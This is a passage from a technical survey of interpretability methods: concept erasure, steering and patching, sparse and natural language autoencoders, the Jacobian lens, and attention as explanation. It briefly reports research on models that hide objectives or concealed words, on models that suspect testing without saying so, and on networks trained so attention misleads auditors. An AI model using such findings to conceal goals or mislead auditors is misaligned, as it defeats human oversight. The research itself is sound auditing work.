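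LEACE is much more selective than INLP. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360, and a probe could still read some of the information. Erasing the tags did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, so the two methods give different answers about where the tags matter. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that removing random directions hurt the model more than INLP did in two of three cases. Random removal was never more harmful than LEACE or mean projection, a simpler method that also equalises the class means.

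LEACE changes the rest of the activations so little that researchers can apply it at every layer. They have to fit it to each layer in turn, since erasure at one layer changes the activations at the next. Erasing part-of-speech information this way raised LLaMA-7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces had no effect. In Pythia-12B the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 achieved by predicting from token frequencies alone. Losing part-of-speech information should not make a model worse than a predictor that ignores context, so some of the damage probably came from making the activations unlike those the model normally produces.

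### Why the most readable layer may not matter most

Jiang also removed the probe's direction at each layer in turn. On the bracket task, removal never did the most damage at the layer with the best probe.

| Model | Best layer for the probe | Drop there | Most damaging layer | Drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

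Removing the direction a probe reads may do little damage even when the layer represents the property clearly enough for the probe to be accurate, because the damage depends on what later layers do with that direction. Near the end of the network, the model may already have used the property, or may represent it in so many directions that losing one has little effect. If the direction is removed early in the network, later attention layers may be able to recover the property from other tokens.

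The layer where removing a property does the most damage can come before or after the layer where a probe reads it best, or be the same layer. It came before in Jiang's bracket experiments. It came after for parts of speech in BERT, which are most readable before layer 11, where LEACE did the most damage. On parity, both peaks for Pythia-160M were at the last layer. Jiang's comparison has a weakness shared by all single-direction removals, which is that the property survives them.

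### Properties that linear erasure misses

A model can also use a property that no linear probe can read. Suppose one class has activations at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both class means are (0, 0), so LEACE leaves the activations unchanged, but a small MLP can tell the classes apart by checking whether the signs match. The MLPs inside a transformer could do the same. So if linear erasure has no effect on a model's output, the model may still be using the property in a nonlinear form.

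One of Jiang's small Mamba models probably did this. After INLP removed 23 directions from its last layer, a new linear probe for parity was only 51.4% accurate, yet the model still solved the task. At most a normalisation step and the output layer come after that point, and neither moves information between tokens, so the altered vectors must still have contained the answer.

Before erasure, MLP probes were at most 0.75 percentage points more accurate than linear ones at the layers Jiang focused on. This does not show what remains after erasure, because a model can encode the same property both linearly and nonlinearly. Researchers have tried nonlinear erasure, but methods that block one kind of nonlinear probe generally fail to block others. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail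 how the data were generated.

### Steering and dormant directions

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations h, giving h′ = h + αv, to test whether the output changes as expected. If it does, the direction can influence the output, but the model may never use it on ordinary inputs.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x). The output ignores the first value and adds twice the second to the third, which gives x. Adding 1 to the middle value raises the output by 2, so steering works. But the middle value is 0 for every input, so the network never uses it to carry information. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction dormant.

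Activation patching, another test, swaps activations between inputs. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores an activation and inserts it at the same place in a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the activation carried information about the location. In Mamba-130M, Jiang swapped the activation at the answering token, one block before the end. On parity, this restored 97.5% of the difference in the correct answer's score, although removing the probe's direction there had almost no effect.

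Researchers can also swap the activations along a single direction v. With activations h_A and h_B from the two inputs, the patched activation is

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

This can activate a dormant direction. In the tiny network, inputs 5 and 1 give hidden values (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). If we replace input 1's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with input 5's, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. Yet this direction leaves out the third value, the only one that normally carries the input to the output. It combines the first value, which varies with the input but cannot affect the output, with the dormant second value.

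Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction representing the order of the names. DAS trains a direction until swapping along it changes the output as desired. They measured how much a swap narrowed the gap between the two names' scores, where 100% removes the gap.

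Makelov and colleagues swapped the whole activation of one MLP layer and measured an effect of −8%, a slight change the wrong way. Swapping along only one learned direction in that activation gave 46.7%. At least three quarters of the dimensions at that point cannot affect the MLP's output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction lying in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%. In the same check on a direction in the residual stream, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, so they accepted that direction as genuine.

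### The dispute over dormant pathways

The developers of DAS rejected the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a genuine direction, the third value of the tiny network, also fails the check. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

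That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling it to that length gives the full output of 5. But the illusory direction gives the same rescaled vector, so the check cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. This supports Wu and colleagues' wider point that the check can misclassify directions.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. The MLP direction changed GPT-2's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components contribute to the answer, so one can matter without changing the answer alone. In a separate experiment on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction would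 probably not generalise.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare swapping activations along each learned direction with swapping the whole activation, which requires no training. They prove that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. Suppose the activations differ by (1, 0) and the output depends equally on both coordinates. Swapping everything changes the output by 1. Swapping along the direction that bisects the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.207, because this leaves out a perpendicular part whose effect is −0.207. If the output instead depends only on the second coordinate, the example becomes a two-dimensional version of Makelov and colleagues' illusion, in which swapping everything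 has no effect but swapping along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output by 0.5.

In six small language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that swapping a direction trained with DAS had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Most of the excess came from the training objective, which rewards larger effects without limit. At the last state before the output, DAS directions typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of replacing the entire input. When they instead trained the directions to match the effect of replacing the input, the two effects typically differed by about 3%. By this standard, even the effect of the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted looks inflated, since swapping the whole residual stream gave only 123.6%.

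Wu and colleagues are right that these effects are real properties of the network, but the network may not produce them on ordinary inputs. At 4,300 of the sites, intervening along the learned direction changed the output, although swapping the whole activation had no significant effect, either alone or together with another part of the same layer. Half of these effects were smaller than about 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input, so dormant pathways may be common but are usually weak.

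## Latent spaces, sparse autoencoders and descriptions in words

An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and rebuilds the input from that code. It learns by reducing the difference between the original and the rebuilt input, so unlike a probe, it needs no labels. Researchers train autoencoders on data such as images and on the activations of other networks, hoping that each part of the code will stand for something meaningful.

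### Variational autoencoders

Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE) in 2013. Its encoder assigns each input x a normal distribution of codes, q(z | x), with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate. The decoder takes a random code z from this distribution and returns a probability distribution over inputs. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

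where E averages over the codes drawn for x, and the prior p(z) makes every coordinate an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second keeps the codes close to the prior, so that random draws from the prior decode into plausible new data. For one coordinate, the KL divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A coordinate that ignores the input has μ = 0 and σ = 1 and costs nothing, while one with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 costs about 0.82. The VAE therefore uses a coordinate only if it improves the rebuilding by more than its cost.

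Many researchers hoped that each axis of this latent space would control one factor of the data, such as the brightness or size of an object, a property called disentanglement. But the prior's density depends only on the length of z, so for any rotation R, Rz has the same distribution as z, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation generates the same data. For example, if one model has axes for brightness and size, rotating its latent space by 45 degrees gives a second model with axes for (brightness + size)/√2 and (brightness − size)/√2, and the two models fit any dataset equally well. In practice, training with the usual encoder can make some axes fit better than others because the encoder treats each coordinate's uncertainty separately, but those axes need not match factors a person would name.

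In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved more generally that any latent distribution with two or more independent coordinates has infinitely many one-to-one transformations that mix all the coordinates and leave the distribution unchanged. One way to build them is to reshape each coordinate into a normal variable, rotate, and reshape back. They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods and found that the random seed and the settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method.

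Extra assumptions can make the factors identifiable, meaning that the data can distinguish them from other candidate factors. If the decoder is linear and at most one factor is normally distributed, assuming that the factors are independent is enough to recover them up to order and scale. With nonlinear decoders, researchers have used side information, such as a label that changes how the factors vary, or pairs of inputs that differ in only a few factors.

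Sparsity is another such assumption. If most coordinates of a code are zero, rotation has a detectable effect. The absolute values of the code (2, 0) add up to 2, but a 45-degree rotation turns it into (1.41, 1.41), whose absolute values add up to 2.83. A penalty on that sum therefore favours the original axes.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies this penalty to activations. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope of undoing superposition. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations. For an activation h,

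z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc),
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is a dictionary direction, and each entry of z is the amount of one feature. Training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ |zⱼ|.

The dictionary has many more features than the activation has dimensions. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features, 32 times the model's width.

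To trace one activation, suppose the vector for "bat" in the baseball sentence is (2.6, −0.8), the dictionary has three features, and all the constants b are zero.

| Feature | Encoder weights | Dot product with h | After ReLU | Dictionary direction | Contribution to ĥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | (1, 0.75) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Wood | (0, −1.25) | 1 | 1 | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.6, −0.8) |
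| Animal | (0, 1) | −0.8 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (2.6, −0.8), so the reconstruction is perfect. The encoder weights for "sport" differ from its dictionary direction because they have to cancel the overlap with "wood". With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Scaling both features down by 2% would lower it to about 0.297, so the penalty makes the SAE slightly underestimate every feature.

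The top-k variant avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of z. But a fixed k doesn't suit every token. With k = 1, the SAE would lose "wood" from "bat" and have a squared error of 1. With k = 2, it would rebuild "bat" correctly but not an activation of (0, 1), which contains only "animal", because the encoder also gives "sport" a value of 0.75. The BatchTopK variant instead limits the total number of values kept across a batch of tokens. With a limit of three for these two tokens, it keeps 2, 1 and 1, and rebuilds both activations exactly.

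Training doesn't name the features, so researchers usually show a language model the texts on which a feature is most active and ask it for a description. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) explains three ways to score the description. In simulation, a model predicts the feature's activity from the description, and the score is the correlation with the real activity. In detection, a model uses the description to pick out the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature. All three test whether a description predicts when a feature is active, but they don't test what the feature does in the model.

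### Do the features mean anything?

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the top-k type recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. Rare features add little to the average error, so an SAE can miss them and still reconstruct the activations well. When all features were equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

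Heap and colleagues trained top-k SAEs on Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and, as null models, on copies with random weights. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and both were well above those of a control in which every occurrence of a token received a new random vector. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. The scores separated trained and random models better when the models were small, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference.

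One reply is that a random network still passes on the structure of its input, so an SAE may be describing that network correctly. In support of this, a typical feature in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected if they were becoming more abstract, but the usual scores do not reflect this difference.

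Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations while keeping parts of the SAEs random. Their scores were close to those of ordinary SAEs on description quality (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and targeted edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). However, one of these baselines is less random than it sounds, because each dictionary direction can move until its cosine with its starting direction falls to 0.8. It can then have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the start, compared with about 0.02 by chance at this width.

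Another concern is stability. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn substantially different features. If two dictionaries conflict, at most one can describe the features the model actually uses, although both may be useful.

### Do the features help?

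Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs on the practical task of building probes for 113 yes-or-no properties from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. For each property, they used validation data to choose the best method, once from five standard methods and once from those five plus SAE probes. With SAE probes included, they chose one for 14 properties, but average performance on the test data fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no overall gain when the training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

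They often did worse than logistic regression on data unlike the training set. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. The SAE probe won on 19.6% of datasets when it could use every token and the standard probe could use only the last, but on 8.7% when the standard methods could also combine tokens.

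Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. Lewis Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' messages. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on new kinds of data. Probes on about 20 SAE features fit the training data well but did distinctly worse on new kinds of data. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

The strongest evidence for learned dictionaries comes from interventions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a "California" feature, the model answered "Sacramento". The features came from a transcoder, a relative of the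 SAE that imitates the model's computation, but the changed answer came from the original model. This shows that the feature can carry an intermediate step, at least for this prompt. The experiment took a lot of human work for one question.

SAEs can also find things nobody has labelled. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one feature kept marking sentences labelled grammatical in a standard dataset as ungrammatical, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, this feature was more accurate than logistic regression, although logistic regression could also have revealed the problem. Saurez and colleagues found that SAEs trained without class labels learned features aligned with the vectors for the class names.

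Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are meant for such discovery, and that probing tests are a poor measure of them because the researcher supplies the concept in advance. This is a fair reply to the probing results, but an SAE's dictionary may lack the concept a researcher most needs to discover. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find a model's hidden objective. SAEs trained on generic text did not reliably help, although SAEs trained on the model's own training data had helped in an earlier study.

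By late 2026, researchers still used SAEs to suggest hypotheses and check other methods, but no longer took a readable feature as proof of a mechanism. An October survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), distinguishes whether a feature is interpretable from whether it explains the model's computation, and calls for evaluations under matched conditions.

### Natural language autoencoders

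Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), published in May 2026, uses English text in place of a dictionary. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation.

1. Record an activation h at one layer and rescale it to length 1.
2. Insert h into the verbaliser's prompt, in the place of a token's embedding, and have the verbaliser write several descriptions.
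3. Have the reconstructor read each description and produce an estimate ĥ.
4. Reward each description according to how small |h − ĥ|² is, and use reinforcement learning to make the better descriptions more likely.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

Without initial training, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the preceding text. After this training, the two parts together explained 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. A penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to its initial style.

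The descriptions were tested on five tasks with known answers, and scores rose during training for all three Claude models studied. Some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on one classification task. A language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tests compare versions of an NLA but don't show that an NLA is needed. Anthropic has also used NLAs in safety audits, for example to look for signs that a model suspects, but doesn't say, that it is being tested.

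NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has processed, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading descriptions for themes and checking conclusions by other means. They also acknowledge that the verbaliser, as a full language model, could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

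### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

The reconstruction error has a symmetry much like the VAE's. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "rewarded" and "penalised" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. The reconstructions and their error would stay the same, but the descriptions would be false. Any other one-to-one recoding of the text would also leave the error unchanged if the reconstructor reversed it. Only the initial training on summaries and the penalty on changes of style push the words towards their ordinary meanings.

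Šekrst and Geld show that a description can mislead even if its words keep their meanings. Their example is a description that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector, so the second part could be false or missing with little or no increase in reconstruction error. Reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, and a description can do that without explaining what the activation does.

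Some results suggest that the reconstructor is at least sensitive to truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims about the text and found that the error increased more when the deleted claim was true than when it was false. But deleting false claims related to the text also increased the error more than deleting unrelated ones, which Šekrst and Geld take as a sign that the error measures closeness rather than truth. The effect was also too noisy for checking individual claims, and the test didn't cover claims about the model's reasoning.

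Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that reconstruction in NLAs for Qwen3-8B kept improving after the first 100 of 500 training iterations, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model solved mathematics problems and when a passage was written. They also trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description. It explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for an NLA that read the activations of 12 tokens. A verbaliser could therefore earn much of its reward by quoting the text.

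Bazzani and Mossing found that rewarding factual accuracy helped when they did it briefly at the end of training. When they rewarded it throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims, but mainly because they became vaguer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also evaluates truth separately from reconstruction, judging each claim individually.

The descriptions can still contain real information. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B guessed a writer's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the essay itself. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a word. An NLA revealed the word in most cases by describing how these models' activations differed from the original model's.

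Interventions can test what a description means, which reconstruction cannot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instructed Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, then asked for an odd number, and it usually gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, reconstructed both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. If the verbaliser had used each word to mean the other, the edit should have made odd numbers less frequent. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the answer but point out that it could represent the task's instructions instead of a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and it did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

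### The Jacobian lens

A lens translates an activation into a ranked list of words without training a second language model to describe it. The simplest version, the logit lens, multiplies a middle-layer activation by the output matrix W_U, as if the activation came from the last layer. It works poorly in early layers, which represent information differently from the last layer. Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for this.

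The correction is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. Each entry measures how much one coordinate of the last layer changes when one coordinate of the earlier layer changes slightly. The researchers calculate this matrix for the current token and all later ones, and average it over positions and 1,000 prompts. With J as the average for a layer, the lens is

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h)),

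where norm is the model's final normalisation and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The averaging picks out words that an activation tends to make the model say across many contexts, either immediately or later. It also means that the lens can miss a direction that raises a word's score in some contexts and lowers it equally in others.

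In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the output. In another test, the model thought of a sport and then named it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and swapping the lens directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" changed the answer to "Rugby".

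The researchers then split the vector for a whole concept into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6–7% of the variance. After they rescaled both parts to the same size, swapping the lens part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. Variance is again a poor guide to importance here. Some of the lens part's advantage comes from the method, which selects directions for their effect on words. The basic lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token.

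In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) tested whether the lens can show where to place a probe. They studied two language models that reasoned in text about how to move through a grid. For each token, they summed the probabilities the lens assigned to direction words and called the logarithm of the sum "loudness". They then trained probes to predict which move the model would choose if it had to answer at that point.

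In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on random tokens reached 75.1% accuracy on the loudest tokens and 65.5% on random ones, where guessing gives 25%. The relationship between loudness and accuracy held when direction words and their neighbours were excluded, so the lens did more than locate places where the model writes "left" or "up". It was less useful for choosing a layer, because the loudest layer was close to the best one but not clearly better than the middle one.

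At the loudest layer, the lens's top-ranked move was right only 26.6% of the time. Loudness showed where a probe could read the model's choice of move, but the lens's top-ranked words did not reveal that choice.

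## What attention patterns show

A model computes attention weights as it runs, so researchers can study them without first training a probe or a sparse autoencoder. The weights also look easy to interpret, since each one is the share of a token's update that comes from another token. Researchers have therefore often highlighted the words with the largest weights as the reasons for a model's answer. They have debated since 2019 whether this is justified.

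### The formula and its summaries

Suppose that in one head, token i has the query qᵢ and token j has the key kⱼ, each with d_h coordinates. The attention weight is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d_h) / Σₙ exp(qᵢ·kₙ / √d_h),

where n runs over every token up to and including i. This is the softmax function. The head then adds Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ to token i's residual stream, where vⱼ is token j's value vector after the head's final linear map.

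A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 attention weights for every pair of tokens, so researchers usually reduce them to a few summaries.

| Summary | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weight | average of αᵢⱼ over heads and layers | how much attention token i gives token j overall |
| Entropy | −Σⱼ αᵢⱼ ln αᵢⱼ | 0 if one token has all the weight, ln n if n tokens share it equally |
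| Attention distance | Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(i − j) | how many tokens back the attention goes on average |
| First-token share | average of αᵢ₁ over i | how much attention goes to the opening token |
| Rollout | product of the layers' adjusted weight matrices | estimated flow from token j to token i through all layers |

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, used such summaries to compare small language models. In OPT-1.3B, the entropy fell steadily from 3.91 in the first layer, equivalent to an equal spread over about 50 tokens, to 0.79 near the last layer, equivalent to about two tokens. The mean attention weight was 79% lower on a token 50 places back than on one five places back in OPT-1.3B, and 90% lower in GPT-2.

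Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced rollout in 2020 to follow information through several layers. It averages the weights over the heads in each layer, assigns half of every token's update to the token itself to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the resulting matrices. Suppose "bat" gives "put" a weight of 0.8 in the second layer, and "put" gives "baseball" a weight of 0.6 in the first. Halving both weights gives a flow of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 from "baseball" to "bat" by this route, even if "bat" never attends to "baseball" directly. The fixed half is a convention, since the real proportion varies between tokens and layers.

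### Why a weight is not a contribution

All of these summaries ignore the value vectors. If a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token whose value vector has length 0.1, it adds a vector of length 0.09. A weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 5 adds a vector of length 0.5, which is more than five times as long.

Direction matters too, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine all three factors:

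cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × (|vⱼ| / |oᵢ|) × cos(vⱼ, oᵢ),

where oᵢ is the output of the whole attention layer for token i. The contributions of all heads and tokens add up to 1, and a negative one means that the value vector points against the output. If the two tokens in the example are the only ones and their value vectors are at right angles, the token with 90% of the attention contributes 3% of the output. If the value vectors point in opposite directions, it contributes −22% and the other token 122%.

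To test the measure, Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens by the size of their average contribution to later tokens. They then zeroed the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, contribution weights identified important and unimportant tokens better than attention weights at every removal rate. Multiplying attention by the length of the value vector helped, and also including its direction helped most. The test somewhat favours the new measure, because zeroing a value vector removes the quantity that contribution weights include and attention weights ignore. But they measured the damage in the model's final predictions, which contribution weights don't use.

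In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in contributions for tokens after the first, and attention multiplied by direction explained 83%. For the first token, attention alone explained only 8%.

A large contribution still doesn't show that the model used the word at that position. In later layers, a token's vector also contains information from earlier tokens, and what the token contributes may not affect the model's output.

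### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the words' vectors for a classifier to use. Jain and Wallace argued that if the attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different predictions.

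"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a slight change in each word, and with the effect of deleting each word. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 for gradients and about 0.3 for deletion. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the agreement with gradients was about 0.65.

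Jain and Wallace then shuffled the weights, which often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same. But when the network detected diabetes from a patient's medical notes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

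The result is less surprising because, in a recurrent network, each word's vector contains information about the words around it. In the extreme case where all the vectors are identical, any weights that add up to 1 give the same average.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the alternative weights didn't come from any model. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text after training, and an average review has 179 weights to adjust but only one output to preserve. Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention. With equal weights on every word, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy on the positive class, from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics, so that task is a poor test of attention. On diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. When they retrained the networks with different random seeds, the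 weights for patients without diabetes already varied widely between runs, which makes the variation found by deliberate search less striking.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained an adversary, a complete network that matched the original's predictions while using different attention weights. It was as accurate as the original, though its attention weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. Finally, they gave each set of attention weights to a simple model that processed each word separately.

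| Weights given to the simple model | F1, diabetes | F1, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original network's attention weights helped the simple model most, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. On a fourth dataset, about anaemia, the adversary's weights helped equally, but they were also closer to the original's.

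Both papers found that a network can reach the same predictions with different attention weights, so the weights alone don't identify a single explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. Attention can be plausible without being faithful. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes networks trained so that their attention weights mislead an auditor, and people found these weights more believable than those of Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary.

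### Newer tests in transformers

Transformers have many heads and layers, so a single attention weight is likely to matter even less. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount that Paul Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time in 2019. Most heads contributed little, and those with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important.

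Dangal and Shakya tested the opposite intervention in July 2026 by increasing attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation, tokens that may help carry context along a sentence. They added a constant to these tokens' scores before the softmax, which raised their mean attention weights by 16–24%. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement in retaining context over distance. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at short distances and got slightly worse at longer ones, while LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse. The LLaMA results come from only two random seeds per model, and the researchers confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens.

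They also conclude that how quickly attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model recalls a name from earlier in the text. Their main evidence is that OPT-1.3B recalled names better than LLaMA-3.2-1B at 80 tokens (84% versus 58.5%). But OPT's attention also fell more slowly, so this result is consistent with the link they reject. Stronger evidence for their view is that both models recalled names better at longer distances, where mean attention weights were lower, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

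Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared attention-based explanations with chance in seven models on four tasks. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens that received the most attention, deleted the rest and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They did the same with 50 random token sets of equal size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserved less of the prediction than the attention-based set did, so 50% is chance.

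Attention's win rate was below 50% in 4 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Its highest was 94.9%, for Qwen 2.5 on film reviews. Gradient-based explanations fell below 50% in 14 of the 28, so a weak correlation with gradients, as in Jain and Wallace's first test, may not be strong evidence against attention.

Whether an explanation appears faithful can depend on how researchers remove the tokens it did not select. Deletion leaves unnatural fragments, so Basu and Chakraborty also tried replacing those tokens with ones from other texts. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, switching from deletion to replacement lowered Llama 3.2's win rate from 86.4% to 42.6%, while Qwen 2.5's stayed at about 77%. Of the 28 combinations, five crossed the 55% threshold for positive evidence when the method changed. In three models, win rates barely correlated with how well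 the selected tokens matched those that people had marked as reasons, so a plausible explanation was no more likely to be faithful.

### Attention sinks

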